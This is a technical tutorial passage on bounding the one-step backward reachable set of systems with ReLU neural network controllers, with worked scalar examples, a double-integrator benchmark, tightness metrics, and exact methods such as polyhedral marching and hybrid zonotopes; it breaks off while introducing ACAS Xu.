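# Bounding the One-Step Backward Reachable Set of a System with a ReLU Neural Network Controller

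## Background: the controlled system, the network and the verifier

The one-step backward reachable set of a controlled system is the set of all states from which the controller's next action takes the system into a specified region. This region is usually one the system must avoid, such as the space an obstacle occupies, so an engineer who knows the set knows which states to avoid one step before a collision. Computing the set exactly is intractable in general when the controller is a neural network, so in practice one computes a simpler region that is guaranteed to contain it. If the system starts the step outside this simpler region, it cannot end the step in the obstacle.

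Bounding the one-step backward reachable set requires a model of the system, the weights of the network and a verifier. A verifier is a program that proves statements about a network's behavior for all inputs in a given region.

### The system and its controller

Time runs in steps of fixed length. The state x is a list of n numbers that describes the system now, for instance the position and velocity of a cart on a rail. The control input u is the action that the controller applies during the step. A function p, the dynamics, gives the next state:

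x⁺ = p(x, u)

Much of the work in this area assumes that the dynamics are linear:

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + c

The matrix A determines how the current state affects the next state, B determines how the input changes the state, and the constant vector c represents influences that the controller does not control, such as gravity. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) covers both the linear and the nonlinear case.

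The controller π is a feedforward network with ReLU activations, where ReLU(s) = max(0, s). It computes u = π(x) layer by layer, starting from z⁰ = x:

zᵏ⁺¹ = ReLU(Wᵏzᵏ + bᵏ) for each hidden layer, and π(x) = Wᴹzᴹ + bᴹ at the end

Here the W are weight matrices, the b are bias vectors, and M is the number of hidden layers. ReLU acts separately on each coordinate, called a neuron. A neuron is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs its input unchanged. Substituting the controller into the dynamics gives the closed-loop map f(x) = p(x, π(x)), which depends only on the current state.

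Actuators have limits, and nothing in the last layer of the network enforces them. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, build the limits into the network. If the input must stay between u_min and u_max, the expression

u_max − ReLU(u_max − u_min − ReLU(u − u_min))

equals u when u is within the limits and equals the nearer limit when it is not. Two extra ReLU layers therefore do the clipping and the controller remains a ReLU network, at the price of more nonlinearity for the verifier to handle.

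The analysis also needs a domain D, the bounded set of present states it considers, because the obstacle alone does not limit where the system could have been one step earlier. A vehicle at enormous speed could reach the obstacle from far away in a single step. Rober and colleagues point out that the set of dangerous positions may then be very large, even though the operator knows that the vehicle never goes so fast. Leaving such speeds out of D is a modelling decision, and a bound computed over D applies only to states in D.

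### An example with one state and one neuron

Let x⁺ = x + u with u = −2·ReLU(x). The domain is D = [−3, 2] and the target set, the region of next states to avoid, is T = [−1, −0.5].

If x ≤ 0, then ReLU(x) = 0, so u = 0 and x⁺ = x. If x > 0, then u = −2x and x⁺ = x − 2x = −x. In both cases, f(x) = −|x|. The states 0.75 and −0.75 both have the next state −0.75, which is in T, so even in this small system the next state does not determine the present one.

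Many verifiers accept only a network as input, so the term x in x + u has to pass through neurons as well. The identity x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) would do, and it gives f(x) = −ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, prefer to shift the state by its lower limit. Since x ≥ −3 everywhere in D, x equals ReLU(x + 3) − 3 there, and

f(x) = ReLU(x + 3) − 3 − 2·ReLU(x)

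The first ReLU never cuts anything off inside D, so the verifier can treat it as exactly linear.

### Regions and optimisation problems

A half-space is the set of points that satisfy one linear inequality a·x ≤ b. In the plane, it is everything on one side of a line. A polytope is a bounded intersection of finitely many half-spaces. A box is a polytope defined only by a lower and an upper limit on each coordinate.

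Boxes are easy to store and check, but they fit slanted sets badly. The smallest box around the diagonal segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is the whole unit square. Adding the half-spaces x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 and x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0 reduces the square to the segment. *DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) bounds backward reachable sets with polytopes for this reason. A polytope can be described by its inequalities or by its corners, and the two descriptions can differ greatly in length. For example, a six-dimensional box takes 12 inequalities but has 64 corners.

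A linear program (LP) is the problem of minimising or maximising a linear function subject to linear equalities and inequalities. Over a polytope, the optimum lies at a corner. Minimising over a box doesn't require a solver, because the minimum is reached by setting each coordinate with a positive coefficient to its lower limit and each coordinate with a negative coefficient to its upper limit. For example, the minimum of x₁ − x₂ over the box [4.5, 5] × [−0.25, 0.25] is 4.5 − 0.25 = 4.25. For general polytopes, the running time of good LP algorithms grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

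Polytopes are convex, which means that the straight segment between any two of their points stays inside. Linear inequalities in x alone therefore cannot express a condition such as "x lies in [−3, −1] or in [1, 2]". A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can, because some of its variables may take only whole-number values, here 0 or 1. With one such variable z, the condition becomes

−3 + 4z ≤ x ≤ −1 + 3z

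Setting z = 0 gives the interval [−3, −1], and setting z = 1 gives [1, 2]. A ReLU likewise has two cases, off and on, so one 0–1 variable per neuron can encode it. This encoding requires a search over the settings of these variables, and the number of possible settings doubles with each variable added.

If the solver lets z take any value between 0 and 1, the MILP becomes an LP, but the gap closes because z = 0.5 admits every x from −1 to 0.5. The looser constraints are called a relaxation. They admit everything that the exact constraints admit and possibly more, so the minimum over the relaxation may be lower than the true minimum but never higher, which makes it a safe lower limit.

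### What a verifier does, and the backward question

A neural network verifier normally takes a set of inputs and bounds the outputs. Given an input set S and a vector a, it computes a provable lower bound on a·π(x) for all x in S. Researchers developed many of these tools for image classification, which involves no dynamics. In that setting, S contains all small perturbations of an image, and the verifier tries to prove that none of them changes the label the classifier assigns. Testing samples cannot prove this because S is infinite.

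The crudest method is interval propagation, which can be done by hand on the scalar example. For x in [−3, 2], ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2], so u lies in [−4, 0], which is its exact range. Adding the intervals for x and u gives a loose bound of [−7, 2] on x⁺, whose true value, −|x|, ranges only over [−3, 0]. The lower bound of −7 pairs x = −3 with u = −4, although the controller applies u = −4 only at x = 2.

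This loss can be enormous. In the 2021 article, Everett and colleagues used the verifier CROWN to estimate the future states of a two-dimensional system over several steps. When they bounded the control input first and then paired every state in the region with every input in the bound, the excess area of the estimate was about 650,000 times the area of the smallest box around simulated states. When they instead kept CROWN's limits on the input as functions of the state, so that each state had its own range of inputs, the ratio fell to about 1,600, which is still poor, and the computation took slightly less time.

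In the backward problem, the region of outputs is known and the inputs are unknown. Kotha and colleagues call this inverse verification, which means finding a set that provably contains every input whose output satisfies given linear constraints. The usable methods bound outputs over a region of inputs, as in the forward problem, and add the target set as a constraint. Pushing the output region back through the layers one at a time is difficult because ReLU(s) = 0 for every s ≤ 0, so the set of possible inputs to a single neuron can be unbounded. The weight matrices also need not have inverses. For example, the matrix of a layer that maps five neurons to one control input has no inverse.

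### Why go backward from an obstacle

Given these difficulties, forward analysis looks like the natural choice. The analyst starts with the set of possible initial states, computes a region containing every state the system can reach in one step, repeats this for as many steps as needed, and checks that no region touches the obstacle.

The method can fail to verify that a system is safe when its trajectories pass on both sides of an obstacle. An earlier conference paper, *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022), describes a robot heading for an obstacle under a controller that steers above or below it, depending on exactly where the robot starts. Suppose the obstacle spans heights −1 to 1, and the robot passes it at height 2 or −2. Every trajectory is safe, but if one convex set represents the possible states, it also contains the line segment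 between a point above the obstacle and a point below, which runs through the obstacle. The analysis therefore cannot exclude a collision, and tighter bounds on the network do not help because the problem comes from the set's convexity.

Rober and colleagues argue that dividing the initial states into smaller pieces and treating each separately works only if a cut falls exactly along the boundary where the controller switches from one side to the other, which may be hard to arrange. Any piece that straddles the boundary still has trajectories on both sides.

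Backward analysis starts from the obstacle, so trajectories that miss it do not affect the result. The analyst computes a region containing all states that lead into the obstacle and checks whether it overlaps the initial states. If it does not, the system is safe for the steps covered, whichever way the robot goes around the obstacle. The same authors confirmed this contrast with forward analysis on a simulated ground robot. Backward analysis may also need less computation. If the controller avoids the obstacle from everywhere, the exact backward set is empty and the computation can stop, whereas a forward computation has to continue to the end of the period of interest.

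Convexity can also hurt backward analysis. In the scalar example, the states −0.75 and 0.75 both enter T, while 0 does not, yet any interval that contains the first two also contains 0. The case for backward analysis therefore depends on the problem, and it applies above all to obstacles that trajectories pass on several sides. Everett and colleagues, in the 2021 article, add that the choice of direction also depends on which set, initial or target, the analyst knows in advance, and which changes often. A fixed obstacle with many possible starting points favours the backward direction.

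### The double integrator

The benchmark that recurs across these studies is the double integrator, a point that moves along a line under a commanded acceleration u. Its state consists of a position q and a velocity v, and the time step is one second:

q⁺ = q + v + 0.5u

v⁺ = v + u

These are the textbook formulas for one second of constant acceleration. In matrix form, A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), B is the column (0.5, 1), and c = 0.

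In 2021, Everett and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 5 neurons each to imitate a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem and then applies the first planned input. The model predictive controller planned ten steps ahead and kept the input within [−1, 1], and it supplied 2,420 pairs of states and inputs as training data. Rober and colleagues used the same neural network controller in their conference paper, as did Everett and colleagues in *DRIP*. Training on inputs in [−1, 1] does not guarantee that the network's output stays in that interval, so the output must be clipped or checked separately.

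With two inputs and one output, this network has 40 weights and 11 biases, which is tiny by current machine learning standards. Larger controllers are still hard to verify in general. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that many tools still handle only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks with piecewise-linear activations, while leading robot controllers increasingly use transformers and diffusion models.

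The target set varies between studies. Kotha and colleagues place an obstacle at [4.5, 5] × [−0.25, 0.25], where the first interval is position and the second is velocity. From the state with position 4.5 and velocity 0.5, the next position is 5 + 0.5u and the next velocity is 0.5 + u, so the system lands in the obstacle exactly when u is between −0.75 and −0.25. Whether this state is dangerous therefore depends only on π(4.5, 0.5), which takes a few dozen multiplications to compute. Verification is hard because it must settle the question for every state in the domain at once.

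## The one-step backward reachable set and the sets it is confused with

For a target set T, the one-step backward reachable set is

{x ∈ D : f(x) ∈ T}

that is, every state in the domain D that the closed-loop map f sends into T. In the scalar example f(x) = −|x| and T = [−1, −0.5], so x belongs to the set exactly when |x| lies between 0.5 and 1. The set is therefore

[−1, −0.5] ∪ [0.5, 1]

The backward reachable set has two separate pieces, one for each setting of the neuron, although T is a single interval. A network with many neurons can produce a very large number of pieces, so finding the set exactly takes a lot of computation.

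Several other sets resemble this one, and some share its name. Confusing them may only make the analysis too cautious, but it can also invalidate a safety argument.

### The any-control set

The any-control set ignores the network and lets the action vary freely. If U is the set of allowed control inputs, it is

{x ∈ D : p(x, u) ∈ T for at least one u in U}

In the scalar example the controller's actions range over [−4, 0], so let U be that interval. Since x = x⁺ − u, the smallest state from which an allowed action reaches T is −1 − 0 = −1, and the largest is −0.5 + 4 = 3.5. Intersecting [−1, 3.5] with D gives [−1, 2], which is three times as long as the two pieces of the backward reachable set combined. This interval contains 1.5 because the action −2 would lead to −0.5, which is in T, but the network applies −3 there, so the system moves to −1.5, outside T.

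The any-control set contains the backward reachable set as long as the network's actions stay in U. Suppose an engineer declares U to be [−1, 0] but does not clip the network's output. The any-control set is then [−1, 0.5], which misses the state 0.75, although the unclipped network sends that state into T. With clipping, the action at 0.75 becomes −1 and the next state is −0.25, which is outside T, so the containment holds. This condition matters in practice because many methods use the any-control set as a starting region.

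The set is also useful in its own right, because no controller that respects the input limits can cause a collision in the next step from a state outside it. In the 2021 article, Everett and colleagues recommend it for controllers that are black boxes or do not exist yet. For the double integrator with inputs in [−1, 1] and the obstacle [4.5, 5] × [−0.25, 0.25], a one-step collision is possible only from positions between 3.75 and 5.75 and velocities between −1.25 and 1.25, whatever the controller.

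Researchers use the phrase "backward reachable set" for both sets. In the 2021 article it means the any-control set, and the network's own set is called the "backprojection set". Rober and colleagues keep "backprojection set" but shorten "backward reachable set" to "backreachable set". *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) and *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) instead use "backward reachable set" for the network's own set, and the FABRIC paper points out the clash. Kotha and colleagues call the network's own set a preimage. The safest way to tell which set is meant is to check the formula. It describes the network's own set if the given controller π chooses the action, and the any-control set if it contains "there exists u in U" or, as in *DRIP*, "there exists a controller π′".

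The word "any" here means "at least one", not "every". In the scalar example, no state enters T under every action in [−4, 0], because those actions spread the next state over an interval of length 4 and T has length 0.5.

### States that may enter the target and states that must

Wind, friction and other effects that the model omits push the real next state away from f(x). A common way to represent them is a disturbance w of limited size:

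x⁺ = f(x) + w

Each state now has many possible next states, so "leads into T" can mean two things. In *FABRIC*, Akinwande and colleagues define a set for each meaning. The may set contains the states that at least one allowed disturbance takes into T, and the must set contains the states that every allowed disturbance takes into T.

If w lies between −0.1 and 0.1 in the scalar example, the may set consists of the states with |x| in [0.4, 1.1], and the must set of those with |x| in [0.6, 0.9]. At x = 0.95 the next state can be anything from −1.05 to −0.85, so this state may or may not enter T. Without a disturbance, both sets equal the backward reachable set. If the limit on w rises above 0.25, the must set is empty, because the possible next states of any state span an interval longer than T. The may set keeps growing as the limit rises, until it fills D.

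The may set resembles the any-control set because both require only one suitable value of an unknown. That unknown is the disturbance in the may set, where the network still chooses the action, and the action itself in the any-control set.

*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026), a short precursor of *FABRIC*, defines only the must set and uses it both for reaching goals and for avoiding obstacles. This is unsound for obstacles, which require the may set. For example, a system that starts at 0.95 is outside the must set and so passes the test, but with w = 0 it lands at −0.95, inside T. The paper's computation does not have this fault, because the solver can choose the disturbance in the optimisation problem, so the resulting box contains the may set. *FABRIC* corrects the definition.

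### Outer bounds for obstacles, inner bounds for goals

Most methods return an approximation, and the application determines whether it must be an outer or an inner bound. An outer bound contains the whole backward reachable set and possibly other states, so if T is an obstacle, a system that starts outside the bound cannot collide with T in the next step. An inner bound contains only states that enter T, but possibly not all of them. If T is a goal and every initial state lies in the inner bound, they all reach the goal in the next step.

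The two bounds are not interchangeable. In the undisturbed scalar example, [−1, 1] is an outer bound and [0.6, 0.9] is an inner bound. The state 0.95 lies outside the inner bound but still enters T, so lying outside an inner bound does not prove that a state avoids T. The state 0 lies inside the outer bound but stays at 0, outside T, so an outer bound cannot prove that the system reaches a goal. With a disturbance, obstacle avoidance needs an outer bound on the may set, and goal reaching needs an inner bound on the must set.

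An outer bound can therefore raise false alarms, and an initial state inside it may or may not be dangerous. If there is no disturbance, running the network once shows whether a particular state is dangerous. For a region of states, the analyst needs a tighter bound or a collision found by simulation.

The distinction between "at least one" and "every" also matters when a verifier supplies only a range for the network's action. Suppose it proves that u lies within 0.1 of −2·ReLU(x). In the scalar example, an error of 0.1 in the action has the same effect on the next state as a disturbance of 0.1. The states from which at least one action in the range leads into T have |x| in [0.4, 1.1] and form an outer bound. The states from which every action in the range does so have |x| in [0.6, 0.9] and form an inner bound. Rober and colleagues define their approximations this way in the conference paper.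 In one sentence, their longer article mistakenly describes outer bounds as a way to check whether states are guaranteed to reach an obstacle. An outer bound identifies only states that might reach it.

Sound inner bounds for nonlinear systems are a recent development. Sidrane and Tumova adapt a technique from image classification that finds the largest region around an image where the label does not change. In the scalar example, it would start from a state such as 0.75 and search for the nearest state that misses T. The nearest such states lie just beyond 0.5 and 1, so the states between 0.5 and 1 belong to an inner bound. The three methods in *FABRIC* start from an outer box instead. SHARP shrinks the box toward its centre until a forward analysis proves that all of it lands in the goal. CRISP samples the box and proposes the largest box inside the convex hull of the successful samples,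 while CLEAN proposes the largest box that contains no failed sample. A forward analysis must then verify either proposal. Starting from [−1, 1] in the scalar example, SHARP must fail, since every box with centre 0 contains 0, which misses T. CRISP's first proposal would also contain 0, whereas CLEAN can select one of the two pieces. Akinwande and colleagues compared the three methods with their own reimplementation of BURNS on five-step problems. BURNS found the largest inner sets for a cart with an actuator, but no set of nonzero volume for a car with four state variables or an aircraft with six. The *FABRIC* methods succeeded on all the problems, and CRISP gave the largest set of the three in eight of nine cases.

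### Why inverting the network does not work

If f had an inverse, the backward reachable set would be easy to find by applying the inverse to T. For a system without a controller, x⁺ = Ax + c, this works whenever A has an inverse. With a ReLU network, the two obstacles already mentioned, matrices without inverses and neurons that output 0 for every negative input, both appear in the two-neuron form of the scalar example:

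z₁ = ReLU(x + 3), z₂ = ReLU(x), x⁺ = z₁ − 2z₂ − 3

Working backward from the single next state −0.75, we find that the last layer requires z₁ = 2.25 + 2z₂. Infinitely many pairs (z₁, z₂) satisfy this equation, including (2.25, 0), (4.25, 1), (6.25, 2) and all the points on the line between them.

The ReLUs widen the search further. A ReLU outputs 0 for every input up to 0, so with z₂ = 0, the pair (2.25, 0) alone could have come from any point on a ray of inputs.

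Only the first layer narrows this down. The two neurons receive x + 3 and x, so their inputs must differ by 3. On the ray, this leaves the pair (2.25, −0.75), so x = −0.75. Among the pairs with positive z₂, it leaves (3.75, 0.75), so x = 0.75. There are two answers, but a program working backward has to keep track of unbounded sets until it reaches the input. In a network with dozens of neurons, those sets would have dozens of dimensions.

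Changing the network helps only partly. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number instead of replacing them with 0, is invertible, but as Everett and colleagues note, the weight matrices may not be. Some researchers design or train networks to be invertible, which excludes most existing controllers. The double integrator's controller cannot be invertible, because it maps two numbers to one. Even an invertible controller does not guarantee an invertible closed-loop map. If x⁺ = x + u and π(x) = −x, the controller is invertible, but every state moves to 0 in one step.

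### Why the domain must be bounded

The same loss of information can make the backward reachable set itself infinite. Consider a system with one neuron,

x⁺ = x + 1 − ReLU(x)

and T = [0.5, 1.5]. If x ≤ 0, the next state is x + 1, which lies in T when x is at least −0.5. If x > 0, the terms x and ReLU(x) cancel and the next state is 1, which is always in T. Without a domain, the set is [−0.5, ∞). With D = [−3, 2] it is [−0.5, 2], and with D = [−3, 2000] it is [−0.5, 2000]. A better algorithm would not help, since all of these states really do enter T.

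The network here can apply arbitrarily strong actions, but limiting the action can make the backward reachable set bounded. If clipping keeps u at −4 or above, the cancellation stops at x = 5. Beyond that point the next state is x − 4, which leaves T once x exceeds 5.5. The set is then [−0.5, 5.5] even without a domain, the same as the any-control set for actions in [−4, 1]. Limits on the action do not always bound the any-control set, however. If the dynamics are x⁺ = u, the next state depends on the current state only through the controller, so the any-control set is the whole line if some allowed action lies in T.

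Some published definitions omit the domain. Kotha and colleagues define the network only on a bounded domain, so every preimage is bounded. In their longer article, Rober and colleagues include the domain in the formula for the any-control set but not in the one for the network's own set.

### Measuring tightness

The whole domain is always a valid outer bound, and the empty set is always a valid inner bound. Validity alone therefore does not make a bound useful, so researchers also report how closely it fits. For outer bounds, they use several measures that have similar names but give very different numbers.

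Kotha and colleagues divide the volume of the bound by the volume of the backward reachable set, so a perfect bound scores 1. They estimate both volumes from a million sampled points. In *DRIP*, Everett and colleagues divide the excess area (the bound's area minus the set's area) by the set's area, so a perfect bound scores 0. Rober and colleagues also divide an excess, but they measure it from the tightest box around sampled states that reach the target, so a bound that matches this box scores 0 even if the box fits the set poorly.

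The scalar example shows the difference. The set has total length 1, and the tightest box around it is [−1, 1], with length 2.

| Outer bound | Kotha and colleagues: bound ÷ set | Everett and colleagues: excess ÷ set | Rober and colleagues: excess ÷ tightest box |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| [−1, 2] | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |

The gap widens for thin, slanted sets. For example, the points in the unit square whose coordinates differ by at most 0.01 form a diagonal strip with an area of about 0.02. The tightest box around this strip is the whole square, which is about 50 times as large but still scores 0 on the last measure.

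Published results for a single algorithm differ in the same way. In their two papers, Rober and colleagues report final errors of 2.74 and 2.97 for their algorithm ReBReach-LP on the double integrator. Kotha and colleagues report a ratio of 4,021 for ReBReach-LP on the same system, ten steps back, compared with 1.46 for their own method.

Claims of improvement are also hard to compare. The ratios 4,021 and 1.46 differ by a factor of about 2,750, which Kotha and colleagues summarise as over 2,500 times tighter. Measured as in *DRIP*, the same two bounds would have errors of about 4,020 and 0.46, an improvement of about 8,700-fold. The 371-fold improvement that Everett and colleagues report in *DRIP* is a ratio of errors, so it cannot be compared with the figure of 2,500.

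A score can exceed the ideal even when the optimisation is good. In the scalar example, no single interval can bring the first measure below 2, because the interval must also cover the gap. Kotha and colleagues found a similar lower limit with a small classifier whose preimage is not convex, where even their exact mixed-integer baseline gave a ratio of 1.47.

The sampled quantities also have errors. If the set fills one part in 10,000 of the sampled region, about 100 of a million samples land in it, and the estimated volume is typically off by about 10%. In six dimensions, a box one-tenth as wide as the domain in every direction fills a millionth of the domain, so a million samples hit the box about once.

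For their six-dimensional quadrotor, Kotha and colleagues give only the volumes of the outer boxes in the three position coordinates. The best box from ReBReach-LP has volume 0.064 and theirs has 0.0000249. They describe theirs as 257 times smaller, but the printed volumes differ by a factor of about 2,570. *FABRIC* also reports plain volumes. Plain volumes can rank two bounds on the same problem, but they do not show how much tighter a bound could be. Unlike measures that divide by the size of the backward reachable set, they are still defined when that set is empty.

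None of these measures depends on where the excess lies. An outer bound far larger than the set still proves safety if it contains no initial state, while a much tighter bound that contains one does not.

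## The shape of the exact set and how it is computed

In the scalar example, the backward reachable set consists of two intervals, one for each state of the neuron. Similarly, a ReLU network of any depth divides its input space into regions and applies one affine function (a linear function plus a constant) in each. Each region contributes at most one polytope to the backward reachable set.

### One polytope per activation pattern

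An activation pattern lists, for every neuron in the network, whether it is on or off. Fix one pattern, and let Sᵏ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron of the layer that is on and a 0 for each one that is off. The layer then computes

zᵏ⁺¹ = Sᵏ(Wᵏzᵏ + bᵏ)

Without the maximum, substituting one layer into the next makes the input to each neuron j an affine function of the state, aⱼ·x + dⱼ. In the first hidden layer, aⱼ is a row of W⁰. In the second, it is a row of W¹S⁰W⁰, so it depends on which first-layer neurons are on. The network's output is also affine, π(x) = Kx + e.

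These formulas hold only where the pattern actually occurs. With linear dynamics x⁺ = Ax + Bu + c, the next state there is (A + BK)x + Be + c. If the target set T consists of the points y with Hy ≤ h, the states with this pattern that enter T are those in D that satisfy

- aⱼ·x + dⱼ ≥ 0 for every neuron j that is on
- aⱼ·x + dⱼ ≤ 0 for every neuron j that is off
- H(A + BK)x ≤ h − H(Be + c)

All the conditions are linear, so if D is a polytope, the solutions form a polytope, which may be empty. A network with N neurons has 2ᴺ patterns, and the exact backward reachable set is the union of their polytopes.

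The scalar example has one neuron, whose input is x. If the neuron is off, then x ≤ 0 and the next state is x, which is in the target set when −1 ≤ x ≤ −0.5. If the neuron is on, then x ≥ 0 and the next state is −x, which is in the target set when −1 ≤ −x ≤ −0.5, or equivalently 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1. Both intervals lie in D, and their union is the set found earlier.

Many patterns never occur. In the two-neuron form of the example, the neurons receive x + 3 and x, so no state turns the first off and the second on. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) work through a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons. Going backward from the output, they split the target into four polytopes at the second hidden layer and 16 at the first, one for each pattern. If a neuron with input exactly 0 counts as off, only five of the 16 patterns occupy any area in the input plane. An efficient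 exact method must therefore avoid listing patterns that no state produces.

### Marching from region to region

Reachable polyhedral marching does this by moving only between neighbouring regions. Vincent and Schwager (2020), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, proceed as follows:

1. Pick a state in D, run the network on it and record the activation pattern.
2. Write down the inequalities for that pattern's region, one per neuron, and delete the redundant ones. To test an inequality a·x ≤ b, solve an LP that maximises a·x subject to the others. If the maximum is at most b, the others already imply it.
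3. Add the inequalities for the target set. The solutions are this region's share of the backward reachable set.
4. Each neuron inequality that survived step 2 is a wall between this region and a neighbour. Work out the neighbour's pattern and put it in a queue, unless it has already appeared.
5. Take the next pattern from the queue and return to step 2. Stop when the queue is empty.

In the scalar example, the computation starts at x = −2, in the region [−3, 0], which contains the part [−1, −0.5] of the exact set. The only boundary between regions is at 0. Crossing it turns the neuron on and leads to the region [0, 2], which contains the part [0.5, 1].

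With more layers, flipping only the neuron that defines the wall in step 4 may not be enough. Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(x) and a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(ReLU(x)). To the left of 0, the second neuron's input is 0 everywhere, so it defines no wall, but it turns on together with the first neuron when x becomes positive. The algorithm therefore rechecks every neuron whose inequality coincides with the wall or reduces to 0 ≤ 0. All other neurons keep their state, because their inputs change continuously and are not 0 at the wall.

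The running time depends mainly on the number of regions. Vincent and Schwager estimate this number as roughly Nⁿ for n inputs, far below 2ᴺ. Their examples, some from the extended version, *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022), show how rough this estimate is. Vincent and Schwager cover several time steps by chaining copies of a network that models the whole system.

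| Network with two inputs | Neurons N | N² | Regions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 20 | 400 | 166 |
| Oscillator model, 1 step | 40 | 1,600 | 248 |
| Oscillator model, 10 steps | 400 | 160,000 | 33,946 |
| Pendulum model, 50 steps | 600 | 360,000 | 2,781 |

The ten-step oscillator network has fewer neurons than the pendulum network but 12 times as many regions. The pendulum computation took 87 seconds on a laptop. The closed-loop map for a taxiing aircraft that uses a camera to stay on a runway's centreline had 93,298 regions. That computation took 44 hours, although the system's state has only two coordinates.

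Because the algorithm produces the set piece by piece, it can stop at the first dangerous piece. Vincent and Schwager tested this on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose networks have five inputs and 300 neurons each. They checked whether a network ever outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For two networks that make this error, marching found such a case in 0.01 seconds, while the fastest earlier exact method, which works layer by layer, needed 5 to 7 seconds. Marching had to visit every region to show that two other networks never make the error, which took 20 and 32 seconds, about twice the earlier method's 9 and 17.

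Some trained closed-loop maps are also invertible, even though their individual layers are not. A connected target then has a connected backward reachable set, so the search can skip the neighbours of regions that contribute nothing to that set. For the ten-step oscillator, this cut the number of regions searched from 33,946 to 2,735 and the time from 16 minutes to one minute. Testing for invertibility requires the complete list of regions of the one-step map, so the shortcut saves time only on later targets or longer horizons, not on a single one-step query.

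### Encoding the whole union at once

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, object that marching applies to a network in isolation and not to a controlled system. For linear dynamics, using the closed-loop formula (A + BK)x + Be + c in step 3 easily fixes this. Their own method differs more fundamentally because it never lists the regions.

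A zonotope is the set of points m + Gξ, where m is the centre, the columns of G are called generators, and each entry of ξ ranges over [−1, 1]. A hybrid zonotope also has binary generators, the columns of E, whose factors ζ can only be −1 or 1, and equalities that link the factors:

{m + Gξ + Eζ : Pξ + Qζ = r, each ξᵢ in [−1, 1], each ζᵢ equal to −1 or 1}

Each setting of the binary factors gives one convex piece. The backward reachable set of the scalar example is simply

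{0.75ζ + 0.25ξ}

with no equalities. The setting ζ = −1 gives [−1, −0.5], and ζ = 1 gives [0.5, 1].

A single neuron whose input s lies between −α and β has the exact encoding

s = β/2 − (α/2)ξ₁ − (β/2)ξ₂ − (α/2)ζ

ReLU(s) = β/2 − (β/2)ξ₂

ξ₁ + ξ₃ + ζ = 1 and ξ₂ + ξ₄ − ζ = 1

If ζ = 1, the last equality forces ξ₂ = 1, so the output is 0 and s ranges over [−α, 0]. If ζ = −1, the other equality forces ξ₁ = 1, and the output equals s, which ranges over [0, β].

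Zhang and colleagues link these encodings layer by layer. The result is a hybrid zonotope that contains exactly the pairs (x, π(x)) with x in D:

(x, u) = m_π + G_πξ + E_πζ

The target set T is another hybrid zonotope, with centre m_T, generators G_T and E_T, and its own factors ξ′ and ζ′. The one-step backward reachable set consists of the x-parts of all pairs that satisfy

[A B](m_π + G_πξ + E_πζ) + c = m_T + G_Tξ′ + E_Tζ′

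together with the equalities of both hybrid zonotopes. (The 2023 formula has c = 0, but a constant only shifts the target.) This is again a hybrid zonotope, and building it takes only matrix multiplication and stacking.

If D and T are boxes in n dimensions, the result has 2n + 4N continuous generators, N binary generators and 3N + n equalities. Its size grows linearly with the number of neurons, but the number of polytopes it represents can grow exponentially.

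The authors tested the method on the double integrator with a controller of 10 and 5 hidden neurons, plus two for clipping. For one step, the formula gives 72 continuous generators, 17 binary generators and 53 equalities. They computed five steps in 0.045 seconds, then spent 0.64 seconds solving MILPs to prove that none of the sets overlaps the initial states. BReach-LP and ReBReach-LP, two algorithms by Rober and colleagues that compute outer boxes, took 1.23 and 11.7 seconds and raised a false alarm. The 0.045 seconds understates the exact method's computing time because it covers only writing down the constraints, and the search over patterns starts when someone queries the set. The total is still below 0.7 seconds. For a ground robot with four state variables and a controller of the same size, construction took 0.012 seconds and checking took 0.75 seconds.

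A neuron that is always on or always off over the whole domain needs no binary generator. Zhang, Zhang and Xu, in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems with Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency*, use this to shrink the encoding, but finding the exact range of each neuron requires solving two MILPs. They relaxed some of the neurons when computing backward sets for their 100-neuron test controller, so those sets are not exact.

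In the more recent *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability*, Zhang, Winn and colleagues point out that a single hybrid zonotope is often highly redundant, since many settings of the binary factors violate the equalities. They return to a list with one convex set per pattern and use LPs to discard impossible patterns after each layer. The list is exact for linear dynamics, but their only experiment has nonlinear dynamics, so its results are approximate.

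Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, extend hybrid zonotopes to networks that carry memory from step to step. The user limits the number of binary factors, and the algorithm relaxes the neurons where doing so adds the least area. The result is exact if the limit is high enough. In November 2026, Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, still described exact backward analysis as computationally exhaustive and largely confined to piecewise-affine networks such as ReLU networks.

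### Rounding the state: ACAS Xu

Another way to get an exact answer is to change the controller. Bak and Tran (2022) did this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* for the complete ACAS Xu system, which switches among 45 networks to choose one of five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with each advisory and an intruder that flies straight.

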